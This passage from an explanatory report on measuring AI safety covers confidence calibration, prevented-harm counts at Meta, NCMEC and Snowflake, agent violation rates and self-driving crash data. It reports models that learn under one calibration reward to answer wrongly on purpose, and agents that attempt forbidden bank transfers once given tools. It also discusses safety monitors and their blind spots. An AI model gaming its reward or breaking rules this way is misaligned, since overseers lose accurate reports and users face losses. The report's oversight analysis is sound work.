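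Matsnev mainly studied a different weakness of single scores, which is that a low score may mean either that the next action is difficult or that the request is unclear. In the first case a clerk should check the action, and in the second the agent should ask the customer what they want. Matsnev therefore had agents report confidence in the action separately from doubt about the request, and tested them on tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. On household tasks, separate scores improved a combined measure of how accurately agents asked for clarification by 73% over a single score, averaged across five models. But the method was far from reliable, and GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. Reporting extra scores also seemed to distract the agents slightly, as their average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

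### Why stated confidence goes wrong

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that overconfident models have internal information about which questions they can answer, but that it has little influence on the confidence score they give. Another possible explanation for overconfidence is that models lack this information.

Miao and Ungar asked three openly available models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each question 50 times and measured how often each model answered correctly. They then trained a linear probe to predict that success rate from the model's internal activity before it began its answer. The activity at each layer is a list of several thousand numbers, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them. In one Qwen model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured success rate, even though the model had not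 been asked about its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked.

The weights of a probe can be treated as a direction in a space with several thousand dimensions. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between these two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the Qwen model. Changing the model's activity along the success probe's direction therefore raises the predicted success rate but has almost no effect on the predicted statement of confidence.

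The model's internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence matched less well when it solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar estimated the directions in a second way, by subtracting average activity on low-scoring questions from average activity on high-scoring ones. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. A negative similarity means that activity associated with right answers was associated with lower stated confidence. Miao and Ungar suspect that signs of effort are mistaken for signs of competence, but did not test this.

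They also tested whether the second direction controls what the model states. For each question, they added enough of it to the internal activity to bring the stated confidence into line with the first probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in a Llama model, from 0.351 to 0.033 in a Mistral model and from 0.360 to 0.107 in the Qwen model. This is good evidence that the direction influences stated confidence. The method is roundabout in practice, because anyone able to read the internal activity could use the probe's estimate directly. A shop that uses a rented model over the internet usually cannot read or change that activity. The models were also small, and the tasks were questions with known answers.

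Training a model to act as an assistant appears to be another cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after such training. Accuracy on a broad set of exam questions rose by about 5 percentage points, but the average ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22 when the trained models were used in the normal chat format.

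Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed each trained model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The shop might therefore easily improve its scores by presenting the agent's proposed refund as a clerk's suggestion before asking for a score. This may not work for every agent. In a small comparison by Kaddour and colleagues, both GPT and Gemini were more confident in GPT's patches than in Gemini's.

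### Training for calibration

Developers can also reward a model during training for giving accurate confidence scores. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that the details of the reward matter a great deal. Suppose a model that states confidence c receives

1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one.

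The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus k times the Brier penalty. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this equals p², which is positive for any p above 0, so an honest attempt is better than scoring 0. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right then expects −0.12 from an honest attempt, but it can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

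Small models did learn to give up in this way. In one experiment, Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on reading questions, after removing passages needed to answer some of them. The model answered 21.0% of the hardest questions correctly when trained only to be right, 20.3% with k = 1, and 9.6% with k = 2. Accuracy fell by a smaller proportion on easy questions, as the formula predicts. Setting k = 2 did no noticeable harm on one of the two sets of mathematics problems, so this flaw in a reward may not show up in every test.

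Models trained with the better rewards were about as accurate as models trained only for accuracy, and much less overconfident. Tan, Lin and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and most of the trained models leaned in the expected direction. A developer of a payments agent might reasonably prefer a model that errs towards underconfidence.

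Agents are harder to train because nobody knows whether a step was good until the task ends. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore labels every step with the outcome of the whole attempt. At each step the agent states the chance that it will eventually succeed, and it earns more reward the closer that number is to the actual outcome. Hathidara trained a Qwen agent with 7 billion parameters on recordings of earlier attempts and tested it on further recordings from two text-based games and a simulated shop.

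| Setting | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC of step number and output length alone | AUROC after training, with those two factored out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three settings, the trained scores predicted success less well than a formula that used only how far the attempt had gone and how much the agent had written. The last column shows that training still added some predictive information, since the untrained scores were near chance after the same adjustment. Before training, a simple measure based on token probabilities also predicted success better than the stated scores did in all three settings. This fits Miao and Ungar's view that models contain information their stated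 confidence leaves out.

Hathidara also trained the agent as it played the household game. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC in the first three steps, when the length of a run doesn't yet help predict success, rose by only between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for formatting its score correctly. As with Platt scaling, calibration improved far more than discrimination.

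Most of the gain came from recognising tasks that the agent was likely to fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder. If this holds for the refund agent, training could help the shop send certain kinds of request to a clerk from the start, but would help less with noticing that a particular conversation had gone wrong. The evidence is preliminary, because Hathidara trained each version of the live agent only once and the model is small by current standards.

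### Monitors and changing conditions

The reviewing agents in the patch experiment acted as monitors, models that check another system's output. Ordinary reviewers gave at least 70% confidence to 72% of the patches that failed, and reviewers told to find bugs gave that much confidence to 45% of them. Michael and colleagues also had models rate answers supplied by others, about half of them deliberately false, and again found overconfidence. Both experiments concern errors, but a safety filter is meant to detect harm, which is usually much rarer, and this rarity creates a further problem for its scores.

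Suppose the shop's filter scores each block by how likely the action is to be an attempt of the kind it is meant to stop. In the first month, 900 of 1,899 blocks were correct, so a score of 47% on every block would be perfectly calibrated. If attempts triple and the filter works exactly as before, it makes 2,700 correct blocks and 997 mistaken ones, and the right score is 73%. If attempts fall to 100, it makes 90 correct blocks and about 1,000 mistaken ones, and the right score is 8%. The filter tells attempts from other requests equally well in all three cases, and the right score changes only because the base rate of attempts does.

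The shop can correct the scores if it knows the new base rate. In the first month, the odds that a block was correct were 900 to 999, or about 0.9. Tripling the attempts triples the odds to 2.7, a probability of 73%. But the shop cannot learn the number of attempts from its blocks alone, so it would have to check a random sample of all requests, including those the filter allowed.

Other changes have effects that no formula can predict. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no research question about each of 11 datasets, to be answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). In 100 runs per question, they made changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming columns or adding a sentence about what the user expected. In another 100, they also shuffled every column, which removed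 any relationships from the data.

For 6 of the 11 questions, a "yes" was not well supported, even though a user who ran the agent once might have received one. On a question about schools, the average answer was 55.8, which leaned towards yes, but the answers overlapped too much with those the agent gave on shuffled data to support that conclusion. Rewolinski and colleagues also report that the agent's stated confidence poorly predicted how stable its conclusions were. An operator could use the same method by removing the evidence from some orders and checking whether the refund agent's confidence falls.

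None of these experiments included an opponent who chose the inputs, and good calibration offers little protection against one. The version of the refund agent that reports 99% confidence on 900,000 requests fails on 9,000 of them. A thief who works out what some of those failures have in common can send 9,000 more like them. The success rate at that score falls only from 99% to 98%, so the calibration error hardly changes, but the agent is wrong about all of the thief's requests, with 99% confidence in each.

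### Confidence of success and confidence of harmlessness

In the experiments above, confidence scores estimated whether an answer was right, a patch would pass its tests or an agent would finish its task. None of the experiments had a model estimate how likely it was to cause harm. A manager who reads "average confidence 95%" may therefore mistake it for a 95% chance that the agent will behave safely.

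A confidence score can predict success perfectly without showing which actions were unsafe. Suppose an agent pays 950,000 refunds correctly but never checks the customer's identity in 19,000 of them. A perfect predictor of success would give all 950,000 the maximum score, so it would not help anyone find the 19,000. Low scores can mislead too. If the agent passes a doubtful claim to a clerk, it gets a low score because it failed to finish the task, even though it did no harm.

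Training an agent to predict success would not close this gap, and some methods could widen it. Hathidara's reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task, so it doesn't reward the agent for lowering its confidence after skipping a check. A score that mainly reflects the length of a run could even rise when the agent skips the identity check, because the run is shorter.

Matsnev's agents reported doubt about the request separately from confidence in the action, so an operator could also ask them for the chance that an action breaks a rule. The operator would have to test that estimate separately, using transcripts checked for broken rules as well as for the right refund. If harms were rare, the test would need many transcripts. By the rule of three, the shop would have to check about 30,000 independent requests scored as 99.99% harmless, and find no violations, before it could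 be 95% confident that the score was not too high.

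## Counts of blocked and removed harm in deployed systems

Prevented-harm counts come from systems in use, whereas confidence scores and consistency rates can come from tests. Social-media companies have published such counts for longer than AI developers have. The best-known dispute over them concerned Facebook's figures for hate speech. The company truthfully reported a rate of about 95%, while its own staff estimated that it removed less than 5% of the hate speech on the platform.

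### Removals, proactive rate, prevalence and recall

Facebook's owner, Meta, publishes several figures for each kind of banned content. "Content actioned" is the number of items the company acted on. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines the proactive rate as the share of those items that the company found and acted on before people reported them. Neither figure includes violating posts that the company never acted on.

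Prevalence does include such posts. It is the share of all activity that is harmful, which an operator estimates from a random sample instead of from what it caught. Recall is the share of all violations that a safeguard catches, and an operator can derive it from correct removals and prevalence:

recall = correct removals / (correct removals + prevalence × remaining items)

In the refund agent's first month, the filter blocked 1,899 requests, 900 of them correctly, and let 998,101 through. If a random sample showed that about 0.01% of the allowed requests were missed attempts, the filter would have missed about 100, and recall would be 900/(900 + 100), or 90%. The shop would also have to examine a sample of blocks to estimate precision, the share of blocks that are correct, which was 900/1,899, or 47%.

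Outsiders can't do this calculation for Facebook, because it reports removals as a number of items and prevalence as a share of views. Facebook (2019) explains that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample used to estimate prevalence than a post seen once, which makes sense if harm depends on how many people see a post. The sample also includes views of posts that the company later removed, so the same post can count towards both figures.

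To estimate prevalence, Meta has people label samples of views, sometimes sampling more heavily where violations are likely, and publishes a 95% range. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but not private conversations. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit because the samples contain too few of them for a precise estimate. At a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, a random sample of 200,000 views would contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At 1 in a million, the same sample would probably contain none.

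A prevalence figure can also change when users are seeing the same content as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In the same report, Meta says it will use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If the measuring tool tends to miss the same harmful posts as the removal tool, the estimate will be too low.

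### Facebook's hate-speech figures

In November 2020, Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* reported that the company had acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook in one quarter, and that AI had found about 95% of them. That year, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

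Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in 2021 that gave much lower numbers. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a memo estimating that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech posted on it. The memo describes this estimate as optimistic because more rigorous ones had come closer to 3%, and it gives a figure of around 0.6% for violence and incitement. Another memo gives a figure of about 2% for hate speech and includes a prediction that the company would struggle to exceed 10–20% without a major change of strategy.

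Kissane gives an example of how both sets of figures can be true. Suppose users post 2,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 100 of them, 95 that its systems found first and 5 that users reported. The proactive rate is 95%, recall is 5%, and 1,900 messages stay up. If the 22.1 million items were also 5% of that quarter's hate speech, about 420 million more would have stayed up.

| Figure | Value | What it is a share of |
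|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate, 2020 | about 95% | hate speech that Facebook acted on |
| Internal estimate, 2021 | 3–5% | all hate speech on Facebook |
| Prevalence, 2020 | 0.10–0.11% | all views of content |
| Prevalence, 2021 | 0.05% | all views of content |

Accounts differ on what the internal estimate measured. The memo that Kissane quotes refers to hate speech posted, but Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the 3–5% as a share of the views of hate speech. The two versions would agree only if the posts that Facebook removed had attracted about as many views per post as those it left up. Under either version, the estimate is far below 95%.

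Rochefort and Rogoff (2021), in *Cross-checking Facebook*, concede that the public and internal figures do not technically contradict each other, but they see the choice of figure as part of a long-standing strategy to obscure the truth. At least some of the confusion was probably honest. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), who worked at Facebook, describe the proactive rate as comparing what the system finds with what it misses, although the calculation leaves out missed posts.

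The proactive rate can rise because a company removes less hate speech. Slashdot quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. In Kissane's example, if removals prompted by users halve from 5 to 2.5 and everything else stays the same, the proactive rate rises from 95% to 97.4%.

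Facebook's vice-president of integrity replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He agrees that the proactive rate does not show what the company misses. He offers its rise from 23.6% to over 97% as evidence only that the technology had become better at finding posts before users did. He argues that people should judge Facebook by prevalence, which had almost halved in three quarters to 5 views in 10,000. Facebook also showed posts to fewer people when it was not confident enough to delete them. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* reports that a spokesman made a similar objection to the internal percentages, which he said covered removals by AI and left out posts that the company had ranked lower.

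Rosen's argument holds for what users see. A hateful post that nobody views does little harm, and a platform that deleted more posts on weaker evidence would silence people who were describing or condemning abuse. But low prevalence is not evidence that the safeguards prevented much. If removals had averted 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have received, prevalence without them would have been about 5.3 views in 10,000 instead of 5. The low figure would then be due almost entirely to other causes, such as how posts are ranked or the fact that most posts are about something else. Rosen credits AI with a significant part of the fall in prevalence, but prevalence can also fall because people change what they post.

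A small share of a very large number of views can also be a lot of harm. *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020) reports an estimate by the Anti-Defamation League, an anti-hate group, that daily users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year. At one hateful view in a thousand, this implies about 500 trillion views in total, or roughly 450 a day for each of 3 billion people, which seems high. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too large, there would still be 5 billion hateful views a year.

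Later figures show removals falling for a reason unrelated to safety. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes a large drop in removals of hateful posts after Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations and rewrote its hate speech rules. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports an outside count in which hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. Political events may explain part of that rise, but it would have been a serious mistake to read the fall in removals as a fall in harm.

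Meta now publishes its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, which it estimates by labelling a sample of them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook, so around one action in eleven was a mistake. Meta had earlier said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are compatible because the second is a share of everything users posted, not just of the content Meta acted on. If users posted 100 billion times, 0.1% would be 100 million mistaken removals.

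The older style of reporting is still used for newer problems. In its integrity reports, Meta says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but it doesn't give the prevalence of scams. The 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so Meta could have caught most scam advertisements or hardly any.

### Reports of child sexual exploitation

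Some harms are too rare or too well hidden for random sampling to measure. Halevy and colleagues state that child safety cannot be measured by prevalence. They describe using instead the percentage of enforcement actions that began with AI detection. Like the proactive rate, this percentage excludes any harm that nobody found.

The main public count in this field comes from the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, covering 61.8 million images, videos and other files. América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes* explains that US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material they know about, but no law makes them look for it. Meta's platforms made nearly 11 million reports in 2025 and Apple made 296. Part of the gap reflects differences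 in what the two companies offer, but a company that searches less will also report less, so these counts do not measure how safe each company's services are.

Counts of reported abuse depend on how much platforms search for it, as a change in European law shows. When the change stopped platforms from searching voluntarily for abuse material in the European Union in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. This fall is not evidence that abuse declined, because the missing reports are the ones that searching would have produced. A temporary exemption later allowed the searches again until it expired in April 2026. The 19% decline in reports in 2024 has a similar problem, because the spread of encrypted messaging contributed to it.

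AI made the counts even harder to interpret. NCMEC recorded 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material gathered for training its AI models, so the increase in reports is not evidence of a similar rise in AI-generated abuse images.

The scans used hashing, in which software computes a short code from each file and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, explains that Amazon's reports therefore concerned existing images of real victims, not new images made with AI. An ambiguous box on the reporting form added to the confusion. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that a company could tick "Generative AI" for known images in training data, newly generated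 images or a user's written request.

Amazon counts its 1,120,171 reports of suspected child sex abuse material in 2025 separately from its 26,500 reports of confirmed material. NewsX notes that Amazon set its scans to over-report rather than under-report, which can produce many false positives. Amazon's businesses made a combined 64,195 reports in 2024, and The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes an NCMEC official who called the surge an outlier. A large new source of data and a cautious threshold could explain most of the increase even if the amount of abuse did not change.

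NCMEC points out that the reports were also of little use to investigators, because they contained no information that could lead to an offender or a victim. Keeping such images out of a training set is still worthwhile, but the count doesn't measure how many children were protected.

Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000 reports, six times the 2024 figure rather than 22 times. Just over 7,000 of these reports concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and over 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it. Better detection may explain part of even this smaller rise, as researchers at Childlight, a child-safety institute, warned when they published the figures.

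Surveys can estimate how common abuse is without relying on what companies detect. International Business Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) reports Childlight's finding that 11.9% of children in East Asia and the Pacific reported online sexual solicitation in the past year. Surveys miss some abuse because some children will not disclose it. They are also scarce, and only 22 of the 103 countries and areas that Childlight examined had representative data on abuse both online and offline.

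### Bans, operations, blocks and flags

AI developers count blocked and removed harm in different units, so a reader has to know the unit before comparing counts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Each account may have sent one harmful request or thousands, and one person may have opened many accounts. A reader would also need the number of active accounts to calculate a ban rate. Anthropic would have to examine a random sample of the accounts it didn't ban to estimate how many deserved a ban.

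A "disrupted operation" is a looser unit, a group of accounts that investigators believe worked together. Meta's integrity reports describe an Iranian influence campaign that used invented political scientists to address English-speaking audiences. Meta stopped it before it had gained a real following. Stopping it may have prevented a great deal of harm or almost none, because many influence campaigns might never find an audience anyway. Such case studies are better evidence about methods of attack than about how many attacks succeed.

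| Count | One unit | Exposure needed for a rate | How to estimate missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | an account | active accounts | sample accounts that remain open |
| Disrupted operations | a group of linked accounts | no natural total | compare with groups that outsiders find |
| Filter blocks | a request, reply or action | all requests, replies or actions | sample what the filter allowed |
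| Flags on agents | a session or an action | all sessions or actions | sample sessions without a flag |

Flags need particular care because a flag marks activity for somebody to examine and may not stop it. Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company, has published a rare breakdown of what such an examination found. Snowflake notes that OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for behaviour that does not fit what the user intended. Snowflake's related detector looks mainly for people using agents to attack or misuse computer systems. It reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions, since a single command may look harmless or dangerous depending on what came before it.

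Snowflake tested its own product on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions. No outsider has confirmed Snowflake's figures.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Most of the flags came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and attempts to fix a faulty system. Precision would be 3.4% if the 28 unsettled sessions all turned out to be harmless, and 8.0% if they all turned out to be real detections. A dashboard reading "610 dangerous sessions detected" would overstate the number of confirmed cases by a factor of 29. The 21 confirmed cases include blocked attempts as well as actions that had an effect, so they shouldn't be counted as 21 harms.

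Low precision may be acceptable here. A security team might find it worthwhile to read 29 sessions for each real case, provided the detector doesn't stop anyone's work. Such an imprecise detector would be a poor basis for automatic blocking. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing who had authorised the work.

The review cannot show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because the detector chose all 610 sessions reviewed. Snowflake acknowledges this and does not present the results as the detector's accuracy in normal use. Suppose another 100,000 sessions had not been flagged, and reviewers had read a random 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the detector could still have missed up to about 100 dangerous sessions, nearly five times the number confirmed.

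### Attempted and completed violations

When the shop's filter stops the agent from paying a thief, a count of blocks doesn't separate the filter's success from the agent's failure. The attempt rate, the share of tasks in which an agent tries to do something forbidden, measures the agent. The effect rate, the share of tasks in which the forbidden action takes effect, measures the agent and its safeguards together.

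In the first month, the refund agent attempted a forbidden action on 0.1% of requests and completed one on 0.01%. If engineers got the agent to attempt fewer such actions, both rates would fall, reflecting the improvement. The prevented-harm count would also fall, but that would look like a decline in performance.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to measure the two rates separately. They gave two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger transfers to avoid it. Each model faced the same requests in three settings. In the first, it could only reply in text. In the second, it could make transfers, and the software blocked any that broke the rules. In the third, the software recorded violations but let them through.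 The study ran five kinds of request, including ones that required arithmetic first and ones that claimed an emergency, 50 times each for every model and setting.

Llama 3.1 never gave rule-breaking advice when it could only write text. Yu, Carroll and Bentley report that when it had tools, its attempt rate was 82% and its effect rate was 41% on requests that required arithmetic. They interpret the gap between the two rates as violations that the safeguards stopped.

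That interpretation has a problem, because the attempts come from runs in which the software blocked violations and the completed violations come from runs in which it blocked nothing. If the model behaved similarly in both, the two rates should be about equal. The 82% refers to 100 runs, which suggests that Yu, Carroll and Bentley pooled the 50 runs with blocking and the 50 without. If the model broke the rules in 41 runs of each kind, then 82 of the 100 runs contained an attempt and 41 contained a completed violation. The rate would be 82% in both settings, and the gap would come entirely from dividing the completed violations by all 100 runs instead of the 50 without blocking. This is a guess about their calculation, but 41 is exactly half of 82, and some of their other rates, such as 63% and 85%, cannot come from 50 runs.

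A model that refused every forbidden transfer in text often attempted one when it had the tools. This finding does not depend on the gap, and it is more important for safety claims. The 82% is a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would misbehave, because the requests were deliberately difficult, both models are old by current standards, and the simulation covers a single task, but it does show that a record of safe replies is weak evidence about actions.

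Attempts are harder to measure in live operation than in the simulation, where the software detected every violation. A real filter logs only the attempts it detects, and retries can add several blocks for one task. Counting the tasks with at least one attempt, rather than the blocks, keeps retries from inflating the total.

Attempt rates also depend on how often users ask for something harmful. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, therefore propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a test by the share of real requests that fall into the harmful category:

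expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two results in their published table do not follow from the formula, so the last column below gives recalculated values for all four.

| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real requests | Expected failures per million requests |
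|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but the formula predicts about six times as many failures on sexual requests because users make them more often. The estimate assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as those in the test, and WildChat's users may differ from those of another product. The estimate also counts every failure equally, although 11 failures on self-harm might matter more than thousands of the others.

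### Estimating how much harm a safeguard prevents

Estimating prevented harm from the number of blocks requires the number of attempts, the share caught and the chance of harm if an attempt is not caught. Several study designs can provide these figures, each with different weaknesses.

A random audit of allowed requests shows what the filter missed, but it requires reviewing many requests when misses are rare. The shop allowed 998,101 requests in the first month, and 100 of them were missed attempts. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one missed attempt on average, and none in more than a third of months.

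The shop can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose 10,000 allowed requests scored close to the filter's threshold and contained 80 of the 100 missed attempts. If the shop checks 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the rest, it should find about 40 missed attempts near the threshold, which it would double to estimate 80. The typical error in the total falls from about 100 to about 64. The improvement is modest because the sample will usually contain none of the other 20 missed attempts, which scored far from the threshold and may well be the most skilful.

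Seeded test cases measure the share caught more directly. The shop could mix 300 fraudulent requests into live traffic and direct any payments to accounts it controls. If the filter stopped 270 of the resulting attempts, the estimated share caught would be 90%, with a 95% range of about 86% to 93%. Dividing the 900 correct blocks by 0.9 would then give an estimate of 1,000 attempts. But staff can only plant tricks they have thought of, and a filter that catches 90% of last year's frauds may catch a much smaller share of a new kind.

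Following up blocked cases helps estimate how many would have led to harm without the filter. The shop could investigate a random 200 of its 1,899 blocks by contacting customers, checking who owned the accounts and asking the bank whether it would have stopped the payment. If 10 of the 200 would have done harm, the estimate for the month would be about 95 prevented harms, with a 95% range from about 46 to 171. The estimate is only as accurate as the investigation. It may also include harm that the filter only moved elsewhere, since a blocked thief may succeed at another shop the next day.

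A staged rollout provides the most direct comparison. The shop switches on a new filter for a random half of requests and compares the number of harmful payments in the two halves. In a month like the first, it would expect about 50 in the half without the filter and 5 in the other. The difference would be obvious, but the filter could have prevented harm to about 45 people or businesses in the unfiltered half. If the shop left only 1% of requests unfiltered, it would expect about one harmful payment among them on average, but it would learn almost nothing in a month.

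Random assignment has to be hard to detect. If thieves learn which requests the filter ignores, they will send more of their attempts through those, and the comparison will exaggerate the filter's benefit. Regional rollouts are especially vulnerable to this, though they are often easier to organise. The outcome must also be measured independently of the filter. Europe's ban on voluntary searches removed a safeguard from a whole region and could have helped show its value, but reports were a poor outcome to compare because the safeguard itself produced them.

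Whether such a comparison is ethical depends on what happens to people in the unprotected group. The shop might reasonably delay a new filter for some customers if it doesn't yet know whether the filter works, monitors losses closely, repays them in full and stops the trial once the answer is clear. Switching off a filter already known to prevent theft would be much harder to justify. Deliberately withholding a working safeguard is unacceptable when money cannot repair the harm, as with child abuse or help with weapons, particularly because the victims are often outsiders who never agreed to take part. An operator can still compare a new safeguard with the existing one, use seeded cases, or have the new filter record its decisions while the old one continues to act.

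Operators of automated vehicles also need a comparison to support claims that they prevented crashes, although road crashes leave records that the company's own safeguard did not create.

### Uses of raw counts

Raw counts are good evidence of workload. Snowflake needed enough reviewers to read 610 sessions, dangerous or not, and NCMEC has to process the reports it receives, even those with nothing investigators can use. An operator planning how many staff to employ should look at total blocks, including the mistaken ones.

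Counts can also give early warning of a change in attacks if detection, definitions and traffic have stayed roughly the same. If blocks of forged receipts rise tenfold overnight and the filter hasn't changed, somebody has probably found a new trick or shared an old one. Counts broken down by method are more informative than a total. A sudden rise can also come from a fault, as when a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025. Someone should read a sample of the new blocks before announcing an attack or a success.

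Finally, a block proves that a safeguard was running and able to act at that moment. A sudden drop to zero blocks is worth investigating because the filter may have lost its connection to the payment system. It's also possible that nobody attempted fraud that day. The shop can find out most quickly by sending a forged receipt itself.

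## Crash and incident rates of automated vehicles

Companies that run automated vehicles have come closer than other AI operators to showing, from real use, that their systems prevent harm. Crashes usually leave visible damage or injuries, exposure can be measured in miles driven, and the vehicles can be compared with human drivers on the same streets. A company can estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance and subtract the number its own vehicles had. The result depends heavily on which human drivers the company chooses for comparison, and most of the data come from the companies themselves.

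### Disengagement reports

California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automation stopped driving or a test driver took over. The number of disengagements per mile is an unreliable measure of safety. A cautious test driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble produces more disengagements than a careless one, and a company that tests on empty suburban roads produces fewer than one that tests downtown.

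*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reports left out simulations, testing on private roads and some testing outside California. It also notes that the state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. California has since adopted broader reporting rules, so reports from different periods may not be comparable either.

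A disengagement is more informative if someone works out what would have happened without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove with trained operators on board, and counts simulated collisions as well as real ones. Simulation is a reasonable way to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on how accurately it predicts the behavior of other road users.

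### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Since 2021, a rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, if automation was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is much closer to harm than a disengagement is, but the reports do not include mileage, so they cannot give a rate. They also need a lot of cleaning, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, began with 3,773 filings and ended with 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads.

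Most of the crashes are minor. The original order covered any physical contact, whereas police records of human crashes usually include only those above some minimum level of damage. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have or might have reported 22% of them to the police. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date would not show that the vehicles had become safer.

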